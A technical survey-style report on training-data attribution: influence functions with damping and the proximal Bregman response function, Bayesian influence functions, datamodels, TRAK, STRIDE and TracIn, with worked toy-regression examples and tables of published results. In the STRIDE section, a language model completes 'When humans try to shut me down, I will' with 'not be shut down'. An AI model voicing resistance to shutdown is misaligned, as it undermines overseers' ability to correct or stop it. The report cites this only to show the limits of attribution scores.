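Damping can have a large effect even when the damping term λ is small. Along a direction with curvature c, the undamped formula divides the gradient by c, and the damped formula divides it by c + λ. With λ = 0.001, damping barely changes the estimated parameter shift along a direction of curvature 1, but makes it about a hundred times smaller along a direction of curvature 0.00001. Most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian lie near zero, so the choice of λ can determine much of the influence estimate.

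A small λ also can't remove strong negative curvature. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found an eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet whose regularisation was around 0.0001. Many implementations therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ.

Here Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Cᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G leaves out the curvature of the network, so it has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs.

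### The proximal Bregman response function

To separate the effect of a removal from the effect of further training, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with one that the current parameters already minimise. The resulting proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

Write oᵢ(θ) for the network's output on example i, and ℓᵢ(o) for the loss as a function of that output. Then Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence

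Dᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(oᵢ(θ)) − ℓᵢ(oᵢ(θ̂)) − ∇ℓᵢ(oᵢ(θ̂))ᵀ(oᵢ(θ) − oᵢ(θ̂)).

This is how far the loss at the new output lies above its tangent at the old output. For squared loss, it is half the squared change in the output. The sum therefore penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training set. The middle term raises the loss on z, and the final term is the damping penalty. Without the middle term, θ̂ would already be optimal, so any change from θ̂ is due to z.

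Suppose training on the three points starts from slope 0 and stops early, at 0.5. Continuing to convergence without A then raises the slope to 0.8. This rise comes entirely from the further training, because A lies above the line and removing it lowers the slope. The PBRF without damping instead lowers the slope to 0.2, giving A a score of +0.3, and the influence function gives +0.25. If training had converged to slope 1, the undamped PBRF would match the leave-one-out effect of +0.2. Damping of λ = 1 would reduce the PBRF score to +0.125 and the influence score from +0.167 to +0.111.

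Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from models for several kinds of task. In logistic regression, all five terms were small. In the neural networks, the three gaps dominated, and in most cases the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. For a small transformer language model, which they stopped training after ten epochs to avoid overfitting, non-convergence contributed most.

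On MNIST, they correlated the influence estimates of the change in test loss with the change under retraining from scratch, under warm-start retraining and under the PBRF:

| Network | From scratch (Pearson) | Warm start (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
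| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

A few extreme points probably produced the Pearson correlation of −0.55. The Spearman correlation for the same comparison was 0.01, so the negative figure isn't evidence that influence functions get the order backwards. LeNet's ranking was also mediocre, with a Spearman correlation of 0.52, despite its near-perfect Pearson correlation. With only 20 removals, none of these figures is precise, but the contrast between retraining and the PBRF is clear.

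Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates agreed less with retraining in wider networks, while Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error fell as networks grew wider. Both findings can be true, since a wide network may respond almost linearly to small changes and still have many minima that retraining could reach. The two studies differ on depth, as Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five terms.

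### Whether the different question is useful

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), now has a subsection on the PBRF. But influence functions agree with the PBRF partly because both use the same starting point and damping. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that the PBRF's unusual objective is tailored to influence functions. The high correlations show that the linear approximation works, but not whether users need the quantity it approximates.

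Influence functions are often good enough for debugging, even when they disagree with retraining. Bae and colleagues report that the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which influence functions approximate, identifies mislabelled examples. If a person checks each candidate by hand, no decision depends on the exact scores.

Credit is harder to assign with the PBRF because a contributor's claim usually concerns how the model would have turned out without their data, whereas the PBRF measures only how the finished model responds to a small change in the weight on that data. Because of the low-loss penalty, an example that the network learned early and now fits well scores close to zero, however much it contributed during training. The scores also depend on λ, which the analyst chooses. Damping shrinks some directions far more than others, so changing λ could reverse the ranking of two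 contributors.

Even if influence functions answer a different question from retraining, that doesn't justify using them to predict the effect of removing data. A company that wants to know how its model would behave without a set of books needs to know what retraining without them would produce, and the MNIST correlations between influence estimates and retraining are mostly weak or negative. Retraining noise may hide some agreement with the average effect over many runs, but anyone relying on that agreement has to demonstrate it for the model in question.

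### Further training as a yardstick

Schioppa and colleagues argue that the limit is one of time. They prove that influence functions don't need a convex loss: if the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point θ̂, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the formula approximates it. But training on the reweighted loss need not end up there. If ε is the change in weight and S the sum of the learning rates over all steps, two runs can drift apart by as much as

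CεS(1 + exp(2AS)),

where C and A are constants that depend on the loss. Bounds like this are often very pessimistic, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the drift for BERT on a sentiment task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. It did grow exponentially, although the runs used identical batches in the same order.

One experiment slightly downweighted each of 32 training examples and tracked the loss on 16 test examples as training continued. For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For a ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

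On this view influence functions suit short fine-tuning runs, and Schioppa and colleagues used them to correct wrong predictions. They took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT this worked far better than relabelling random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. On CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2% and shortened the fine-tuning by 6%.

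Wei and colleagues turned further training into a general yardstick for people who have only the final model, such as anyone who downloads one. Their score, with the sign used in this report, is

E[f(θ̂ trained further on all the data) − f(θ̂ trained further without z)],

where E denotes the average over random batch orders. The subtraction removes the effect of simply training for longer, and the ordinary training loss takes the place of the Bregman divergence. One still has to decide how much further training to do. In the three-point model stopped at slope 0.5, A's score is +0.05 after one gradient step of size 0.1 and +0.2 at convergence. Wei and colleagues leave the right amount as an open question.

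Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient-based methods with this yardstick, averaging over 100 random seeds. On four tabular datasets, plain inner products of gradients often matched it closely at first, but the match weakened as training went on. Influence functions computed with LiSSA or conjugate gradients matched it for longer, but never as closely as the inner products did at their best. On CIFAR-10 and sentiment data, every method did much worse, and they concede that the scores there may not resemble further training at all. So the close match between influence functions and the PBRF doesn't fully carry over to ordinary training, even when that training starts from the same parameters.

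Influence functions kept their predictive power on tabular data, whereas Schioppa and colleagues saw it fade. The tabular experiments used smaller networks and averaged over seeds, which may explain the difference.

### Groups of examples

Bae and colleagues saw linearisation errors rise sharply as they removed more of the data. However, Koh, Ang and colleagues found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) that summed influence scores correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects of removing many kinds of groups of training examples, even when the absolute and relative errors were large. Their theoretical analysis shows that this correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

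*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) studies how to find the k training examples whose joint removal changes a quantity most. The obvious method is to take the k examples with the highest influence scores, but the paper proves that this can pick the wrong set even in linear regression.

One reason is leverage, which measures how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself. In the three-point regression, a point's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of all three x² values, which gives 1/6 for A and B and 2/3 for C. Dividing an influence score by one minus the leverage gives the exact leave-one-out effect, so A's score rises from 1/6 to (1/6)/(5/6) = 0.2. Ranking points by their uncorrected scores underrates those with high leverage.

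Correcting each score isn't enough, because points also interact. The exact effect of removing points i and j has the denominator

(1 − hᵢᵢ)(1 − hⱼⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²,

where hᵢᵢ and hⱼⱼ are their leverages and the cross-leverage hᵢⱼ is xᵢxⱼ divided by the sum of the squares. For A and C the denominator is (5/6)(1/3) − (1/3)² = 1/6. The numerator is also 1/6, so the effect is 1, while the summed influence is only 1/6. Adding a second-order term to the influence function's expansion raises the estimate to about 0.31, still far too low.

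Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and duplicates can make it extreme. If a point appears twice in the data and each copy has leverage 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. The opposite, cancellation, occurs when two points each have a positive effect alone, but removing both changes the result less than removing one of them. An adaptive method that removes one example, recomputes the scores and repeats can capture some of these interactions. It also helped in Hu and colleagues' experiments with classification and neural networks, but recomputing the scores takes more time.

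A cheaper correction comes from Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. Let u be the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂) over the group, and let H_f be the Hessian of the quantity f being attributed. To the summed estimate of a removal's effect they add

(1/2n²) uᵀH_f u,

which expands into one term for every pair of examples. When f is a loss, pairs that move the model in similar ways usually get positive terms. The estimate then allows for the joint effect of near-duplicates.

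Heo and colleagues tested this on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9. In all six, the corrected estimates ranked the effects of removing groups substantially better than plain sums did. They also used the term to choose varied instruction-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their selections beat those of the other influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks, while standard influence scores did worse than random selection.

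The correction still misses the interaction between A and C. The query in that example is the slope itself, so H_f is zero. Even for a curved query, C would add nothing to u because it has no gradient. The interaction arises because removing C makes the fit less constrained, but the new term still uses the original H.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by sampling many sets of parameters near the trained ones. The probability of drawing θ is proportional to

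exp(−Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²),

so the samples favour parameters that fit the data and stay close to θ̂. The influence of z on f is then

−Cov(ℓ(z, θ), f(θ)),

the negative covariance of the two quantities across the samples. This equals the rate at which the average of f changes as z gets more weight. Giving z more weight favours parameters with a low loss on z, so it lowers anything that tends to rise with that loss.

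In the three-point model with γ = 0, the sampled slopes have mean 1 and variance 1/6. The Bayesian scores for A, B and C are +1/6, −1/6 and 0, the same as the influence scores. The two sets of scores differ if the query is the loss on C. The gradient of that loss is zero at slope 1, so every influence score is zero, but the Bayesian scores are −1/18 for A and B and −2/9 for C. They are negative because each point narrows the range of plausible slopes, which lowers the average loss on C.

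For larger models, the method uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient on a random batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ̂ with strength γ, and adds random noise. Along the way, the method records the losses on all training and query examples of interest. To leading order, the result is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping strength. An analyst therefore still has to choose γ, along with the step size and the weight of the data relative to the noise.

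Kreer and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-9 with two million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. The method's linear datamodeling score was similar to that of EK-FAC, a leading way to approximate the inverse Hessian layer by layer. It was slightly higher than EK-FAC's when the dataset was small and slightly lower when it was large. Both methods scored higher than plain gradient similarity and a single-model version of TRAK. But scores varied substantially among five repeats of the whole experiment, and the different methods' scores rose and fell together.

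Language models have been harder for the Bayesian method. On Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it scored 0.110 even after a wide search over settings, while EK-FAC scored 0.221 and gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, scored 0.198. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap.

The two methods can also give scores with opposite signs. According to the Bayesian scores, training images of oranges lowered the loss on one photograph of a lemon, but according to EK-FAC's scores, they raised it. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

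Which method is faster depends on the job. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the small ResNet. On Pythia-2.8B, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster at scoring 400 training sequences for 18 queries, because EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation of the Hessian. EK-FAC can reuse that fit for later queries, whereas the Bayesian method runs the network on every training example at every sampling step, or 2,000 times per example in this test. The comparison covered only computing time and memory, because checking accuracy would have meant retraining the models many times, which would have taken too much compute. In their ICLR slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the method currently scales to models of about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens of text, and they list the choice of settings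 as an unsolved problem.

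## Datamodels and TRAK: learning the effect of data subsets

Influence functions extrapolate from one trained model, and their estimates often disagree with the results of retraining. To build a datamodel, researchers instead train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on the query, and fit a formula that predicts this output from which examples were in the subset. The formula's coefficients are the attribution scores. TRAK aims for similar predictions from far fewer models. It replaces the network with a linear approximation and applies an existing statistical formula for the effect of removing an example.

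### Regression on subsets

For a subset S of the training data, let sᵢ be 1 if S contains zᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. A linear datamodel predicts the query's value as

g(S) = w₀ + Σ wᵢsᵢ.

To find the weights, one trains models on m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ and minimises

(1/m) Σ (g(Sⱼ) − f(θ̂(Sⱼ)))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|.

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which makes sense if most training examples have no noticeable effect on any one query. The analyst picks λ by checking predictions on models kept out of the fit.

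In *Datamodels*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues did this for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite photographs. They measured the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on random halves of the satellite data. Including networks trained on subsets of other sizes, they trained about four million.

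The networks were small, and with heavily optimised code each one took 17 seconds to train on CIFAR-10 using one A100 graphics card. A machine with eight cards could train 40,000 a day, so all 300,000 would take about a week. Because the same networks serve every query, Ilyas and colleagues could fit a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, though with 50,000 weights per datamodel they had to write their own solver. Without the penalty, datamodels fitted using 300,000 networks predicted results on new subsets less accurately than those fitted with the penalty using only 10,000.

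### How well a linear function predicts

To test the fit, they drew new random halves of CIFAR-10, trained 100 networks on each, and compared the average margins with the predictions. The correlation was above 0.99, which is remarkable for a linear function that replaces an entire training run. But the figure pools many test images, and some images have high margins whatever the training set, which the constant w₀ captures without any attribution. Plots for three individual images also showed a strong correlation, so the constant doesn't explain all of it. Park and colleagues later ranked subsets separately for each image and found that datamodels had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of only 0.199 on CIFAR-10, although they fitted those datamodels to just 5,000 networks.

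Most users also don't care about random halves, so Ilyas and colleagues removed specific groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen for their supposed effect on a particular test image, and retrained. They chose the groups in five ways, including by datamodel weight, influence score and similarity of representation. Predicted and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images. These figures again pool many test images, but here the constant cancels out because each effect is a difference between two predictions.

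The most convincing test measured how few training images must be removed for the network to misclassify a given test image. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 10, 20, 40 or more training images with the highest weights, retrained, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. About half of the test images needed 250 removals or fewer, which is 0.5% of the training set, and a fifth needed fewer than 40. With the best competing method, getting a fifth of the test images misclassified took more than 600 removals each. Retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the test images. These results are direct evidence about the highest-weighted training images, which the LDS evaluates poorly.

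A datamodel averages over training runs, so it can't explain a quirk of one network. Datamodels fitted at different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of data removal.

### All eight subsets of three points

The three-point regression is small enough to train on every subset. The slope is undefined with no data, so suppose the model predicts 0 in that case. An ordinary least-squares fit over all eight subsets gives a constant of 0.5 and weights of 0.85 for A, −0.35 for B and 0.25 for C.

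| Subset | Prediction at x = 1 | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 2 | 1.35 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 |
| A, B | 1 | 1.00 |
| A, C | 1.2 | 1.60 |
| B, C | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1.25 |

C's leave-one-out effect is zero, yet its weight is 0.25. Adding C changes the prediction by +1 when the training set is empty, by −0.8 when it contains only A, by +0.8 when it contains only B, and by 0 when it contains both. These four changes average 0.25. Each weight in this fit is the average effect of adding a point to every subset of the other points. This is the point's Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. The average counts the empty set equally with every other subset, so the weights depend on what the model predicts without data. If that prediction were 1, the weights would be 0.6, −0.6 and 0.

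In practice, people fit a datamodel to subsets that are all the same size. With only the three pairs, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the set with the smallest total absolute value is +0.2, −0.2 and 0, the same as the leave-one-out effects. Using only single points gives +1, −1 and 0. A's weight is therefore five times as large for training sets of one point as for training sets of two, and both weights are correct for their subset size.

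### TRAK

TRAK stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". The kernel here is a table of inner products between the examples' gradients, and "after" means that the gradients come from the end of training. The algorithm for a classifier has six steps:

1. Choose an output function. If p is the probability of the correct class, TRAK uses the log-odds f = log(p/(1 − p)). The usual training loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a two-class logistic regression. This reduces a problem with a thousand classes to one question, whether the network is right.
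2. Linearise the network at its trained parameters, so that f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ̂) + ∇f(z, θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂). Since the gradients are now fixed, this is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients, with a known constant added for each example.
3. Shorten the gradients. Draw a matrix P of random numbers with one row per parameter and k columns, and replace each gradient ∇f by φ = Pᵀ∇f, which has only k entries.
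4. Apply the one-step leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, which takes a single Newton step from the fitted parameters towards the solution without zᵢ.
5. Average over M models, each trained on a different random subset of the data.
6. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set to zero any score smaller than that amount.

The formula in the fourth step gives zᵢ the score

φᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

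Here φ belongs to the query and φᵢ to the training example, Φ is the matrix with the φᵢ as its rows, and R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The example's leverage is hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ. Park and colleagues found that they could leave out R and the denominator, so the score from a single model becomes

φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This is essentially an influence function that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix and gradients projected to fewer dimensions. The factor 1 − pᵢ again lowers the scores of training examples with low loss. Averaging over models trained on subsets probably weakens this effect, because some of the models were not trained on zᵢ and predict its label with less confidence. Park and colleagues chose subsets to address a related problem with duplicated examples, since some of the models will train without the duplicates.

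The random projection makes the matrix small enough to invert. Each entry of φ is a random weighted sum of the entries of the gradient, and after rescaling, the inner product of two shortened gradients equals the original inner product on average. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For two nearly perpendicular gradients and k = 4,000, it is about 1.6% of the product of their lengths. An error of that size is negligible if the gradients point in similar directions, but it can be larger than the inner product itself if they barely overlap. The matrix P would fill more than a terabyte for a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, so Park and colleagues' software generates its entries as needed and never stores them. TrackStar and LoGra, two later methods for language models, also use shortened gradients.

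The three-point model has only one parameter, so TRAK needs no projection. The gradients of the output are the x values 1, 1 and 2, and ΦᵀΦ is 6. For squared loss, the residual y − θx replaces 1 − pᵢ. It is +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so TRAK's scores are +1/6, −1/6 and 0, the same as the influence function scores. The leverage correction again gives the exact leave-one-out effects of +0.2, −0.2 and 0, but it still does not capture the joint effect of removing A and C.

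### Which parts of TRAK matter

Park and colleagues removed or changed one part of the formula at a time, using 2,000 projected dimensions and only the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. The final version had an LDS of 0.499.

| Change to the formula | LDS |
|---|---|
| None | 0.499 |
| Include the leverage correction | 0.499 |
| Average whole scores instead of averaging 1 − pᵢ separately | 0.416 |
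| Include R | 0.403 |
| Leave out 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Leave out (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ | 0.056 |

Nearly all of TRAK's advantage over plain gradient similarity thus comes from the inverse matrix. The leverage correction, which mattered a lot with three points, made no difference with 10,000 images. Leverages sum to at most k, so here they averaged no more than 0.2. If they are also fairly similar across images, the correction mostly rescales all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't change the LDS.

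TRAK's LDS depends heavily on the number of models used. With a single model, it was 0.096 on the cats and dogs subset of CIFAR-10. The models don't all have to come from separate training runs. On the full CIFAR-10, 100 snapshots from five runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. Increasing the number of projected dimensions raised the LDS at first, then lowered it. Park and colleagues suspect that projecting to fewer dimensions also acts as regularisation. The best number of dimensions grew with the number of models.

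### Speed and accuracy in 2023

The original comparison covered the cats and dogs, the full CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and the text task QNLI, in which a fine-tuned BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question. Times are in minutes on one A100 and include training the models.

| Task | TRAK: LDS | TRAK: time | Datamodels: LDS | Datamodels: time | Influence functions: LDS | Influence functions: time |
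|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.203 | 3 | 0.162 | 500 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 | 20 | 0.199 | 2,500 | 0.037 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | 0.416 | 640 | 0.344 | 176,000 | 0.114 | 18,000 |
| ImageNet | 0.188 | 2,920 | 0.145 | 525,000 | 0.037 | over 100,000 |

TRAK was 125 to 275 times as fast as datamodels and ranked the subsets better. Both methods can do better than the table shows. Datamodels can outperform TRAK with enough trained networks, and TRAK reached 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI with 100 models.

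The comparison with influence functions is less fair. Park and colleagues used LiSSA to compute influence functions for the last layer only, because LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, they also used only one model for influence functions. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer, its LDS on QNLI fell from 0.589 to 0.195, about the same as they report for influence functions. Much of TRAK's lead therefore came from using every layer and averaging over models. In Kreer and colleagues' later tests, influence functions computed with EK-FAC beat a single-model version of TRAK.

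TRAK scores from 100 models were also about as good as datamodels from 50,000 at finding small sets of CIFAR-10 training images that a prediction depends on. Park and colleagues also trained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and removed the 400 training pairs (less than 0.5% of the data) with the highest TRAK scores for a chosen image and caption. After retraining, the model's similarity for the chosen pair fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 pairs closest to it in CLIP's representation lowered the similarity by only 0.11.

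The individual scores were much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scores computed from 100 models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with datamodel weights, even among training images with nonzero weights. The correlation for influence functions was 0.03.

### Where the errors come from

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each step adds. They compare two extreme cases. In one the query is a copy of the training example, and in the other it is independent of all the training data. With n examples, d parameters, k projected dimensions, and B for the length of the true parameter vector, the sizes are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

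| Quantity | Query is a copy | Query is independent |
|---|---|---|
| True leave-one-out effect | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearising | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the one-step formula | at most B²/n^1.5 | at most B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (B²/n) · (k/d) | (B/n) · √(k/d) |

The error from the one-step formula becomes negligible relative to the effect as n grows, but the error from linearising can be as large as the effect itself. The linearised scores for copies are still about B times as large as those for independent queries, so the strong examples stand out.

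Projection can destroy that separation. It preserves inner products, but TRAK also inverts a matrix of projected gradients, and the inverse covers only k of the d directions. Suppose the curvature is the same in every direction. The score of a copy is then proportional to the squared length of its gradient, and a random k-dimensional subspace keeps a fraction k/d of that. The inner product of two unrelated gradients is already small because positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and it shrinks only by a factor of √(k/d). The gap between strong and weak examples therefore falls from a factor of B to B√(k/d). To preserve it, k has to be much larger than d/B².

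Tong and colleagues used a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters to measure how much each approximation reduces the separation between copies and independent queries. They divided the 5th percentile of scores for copies by the 95th percentile for independent queries, so a ratio above 1 means that the two groups hardly overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after linearising, and the one-step formula left it unchanged. Projection lowered it to 1.42 with 150 dimensions, 1.11 with 100, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20. The condition on k is only a rough guide, since d/B² was just 2 in this simulation.

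They also checked the ranking on CIFAR-10, with a multinomial logistic regression that had 1,800 parameters and got only 39% of test images right. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by their true effect and by each approximation:

| Scores | Same top image (of 100 tests) | Same top five in order | Average overlap of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised | 74 | 6 | 77% |
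| With the one-step formula | 75 | 6 | 77% |
| Projected to 1,350 dimensions | 68 | 0 | 58% |
| Projected to 900 dimensions | 44 | 0 | 47% |
| Projected to 450 dimensions | 26 | 0 | 34% |

We would expect 1 match in the first column and 10% in the last by chance. So even the most heavily projected scores carry information about which images matter, but the difference between ranking third and eighth means little.

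When whole scores are averaged over M independent models and projections, the requirement on k applies to Mk instead, which fits with the large gains Park and colleagues saw from adding models. TRAK averages 1 − pᵢ separately, which leaves a bias in the size of the scores that more models don't remove, but gave Park and colleagues a higher LDS. Setting small scores to zero should further sharpen the separation between strong and weak examples.

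The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, a well-conditioned Hessian and a unique minimum for the linearised problem. Most neural networks have far more parameters than training examples. TRAK still got its highest LDS in the QNLI experiment, where BERT had about 110 million parameters, the training set had 50,000 examples and the projection kept 4,000 dimensions. Tong and colleagues sketch a regularised version for larger models and expect the same shrinkage from projection, but they haven't extended the full theory. The guarantee is also strongest for copies of training examples, which a simple search for duplicates would find too. For partly related examples, the effect shrinks in proportion to the correlation with the query, so weaker relationships are easier to miss.

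### STRIDE

For large language models, training even a hundred extra copies is too expensive. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the regression on subsets but simulates the subset models instead of training them.

The method freezes the trained model and assigns every training example to a few of K random subsets. For each subset it learns a small "steering operator" that uses the model's internal activations to shift its output scores. Training balances three goals: each operator should improve predictions on its own subset, leave other predictions unchanged, and have effects that add up across examples. To attribute a query, one applies each operator in turn and records how much the loss on the query drops. A regression with the same kind of penalty as in datamodels then turns these K measurements into a score for every training example.

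There are far fewer measurements than examples, so this works only if few examples matter. In compressive sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, on the order of s log(n/s) well-chosen measurements suffice if only s of the n examples have any effect. The largest setting had 11.4 million examples and 1,000 subsets, and for 50 influential examples s log(n/s) is about 617. The guarantee assumes noiseless measurements and requires a condition on how the subsets overlap, which takes too much computation to check at that scale.

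Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Its LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179. On the three smaller models, the next best method was AirRep, which scores examples with a specially trained text encoder, at 0.141 to 0.159. AirRep was too slow to finish on the largest model. The researchers estimate that it would have taken 116 hours, compared with 9.9 for STRIDE. STRIDE's LDS scores are the best in the comparison, but they are low, and they are weak evidence of whether any single example is ranked correctly.

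STRIDE's lead was less consistent on fine-tuned models. It beat AirRep on two instruction datasets, Alpaca (0.243 to 0.226) and Tulu (0.161 to 0.151), but lost on FLAN (0.193 to 0.211) and SafeRLHF (0.400 to 0.461). The SafeRLHF test is coarse because it uses only five subsets. When Dagli and colleagues used the scores to choose fine-tuning data, STRIDE reached 49.65 on a measure of word overlap with the right answers, compared with 42.97 for random selection. But TF-IDF, a simple word-matching formula, reached 49.47, so this task hardly distinguishes between the methods.

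The weak point is how the method simulates retraining. Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as mimicking models retrained on subsets, but the operators are trained without using any retrained models. An operator learns to do better on its subset, which resembles a little extra training on those examples more than training without them. The training also pushes the effects to be additive, so a good additive fit afterwards is no evidence that real training has additive effects. Dagli and colleagues warn that additivity may fail when a model memorises examples.

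An example from STRIDE shows how hard it is to judge attribution scores by eye. Given the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", the language model OLMo-2-7B continued "not be shut down". STRIDE traced this to a text with advice for federal contractors on what to do during a government shutdown. The document may have shaped the answer, or the match may only reflect the shared words. Only retraining the model without the document could show which is true.

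## Following the training run: TracIn and unrolled training

Influence functions, datamodels and TRAK all estimate how a model would behave if it had trained on different data. As the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, TracIn instead keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters as they change during training. It divides the change in a query's value over one training run among the examples in that run. Unrolled differentiation again estimates the effect of removing an example, by carrying that example's effect through all the later training steps.

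### TracIn

Suppose one training step uses a single example z with learning rate η. The parameters move by −η∇ℓ(z, θ), so the query's value f changes by about −η∇f(θ)ᵀ∇ℓ(z, θ). If f is the loss on a test example and the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z lowers that loss. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these changes over the run. With batches of b examples, the score of z is

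−Σ (η_t/b) ∇f(θ_t)ᵀ∇ℓ(z, θ_t),

where the sum covers every step t whose batch contains z. (Pruthi and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their positive scores mark examples that lower the query's loss.) Apart from the error of the linear approximation, the scores of all training examples sum to the total change in f during training. On a small MNIST network, the predicted and actual changes in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

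The full sum needs the parameters at every step. In practice, people use a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If training uses each example once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant there, the score is approximately

−Σ η_c ∇f(θ_c)ᵀ∇ℓ(z, θ_c),

summed over checkpoints c. With one checkpoint this is plain gradient similarity, a common baseline in tests on language models. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients are tiny after convergence. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last one did.

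The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels were changed to the wrong class that an earlier model had rated most likely. A 56-layer ResNet was then trained on this data, and the images were ranked by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the last layer. TracIn also did better on MNIST, where it and influence functions used every layer.

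TracIn's self-influence is the squared length of an example's gradient, weighted by the learning rate and summed over checkpoints. By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so methods that relied on the final model had less information to use. The test is good evidence that early checkpoints help to find suspicious examples, but it doesn't check scores for one example's influence on another.

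### Why C gets most of the credit

In the three-point regression, the loss gradients at A, B and C are −2, 0 and −4 when θ = 0. One gradient step on the total loss with step size 1/6 therefore moves θ from 0 to 1, which is also where full training ends. The query is θ itself, so TracIn assigns A, B and C scores of 1/3, 0 and 2/3.

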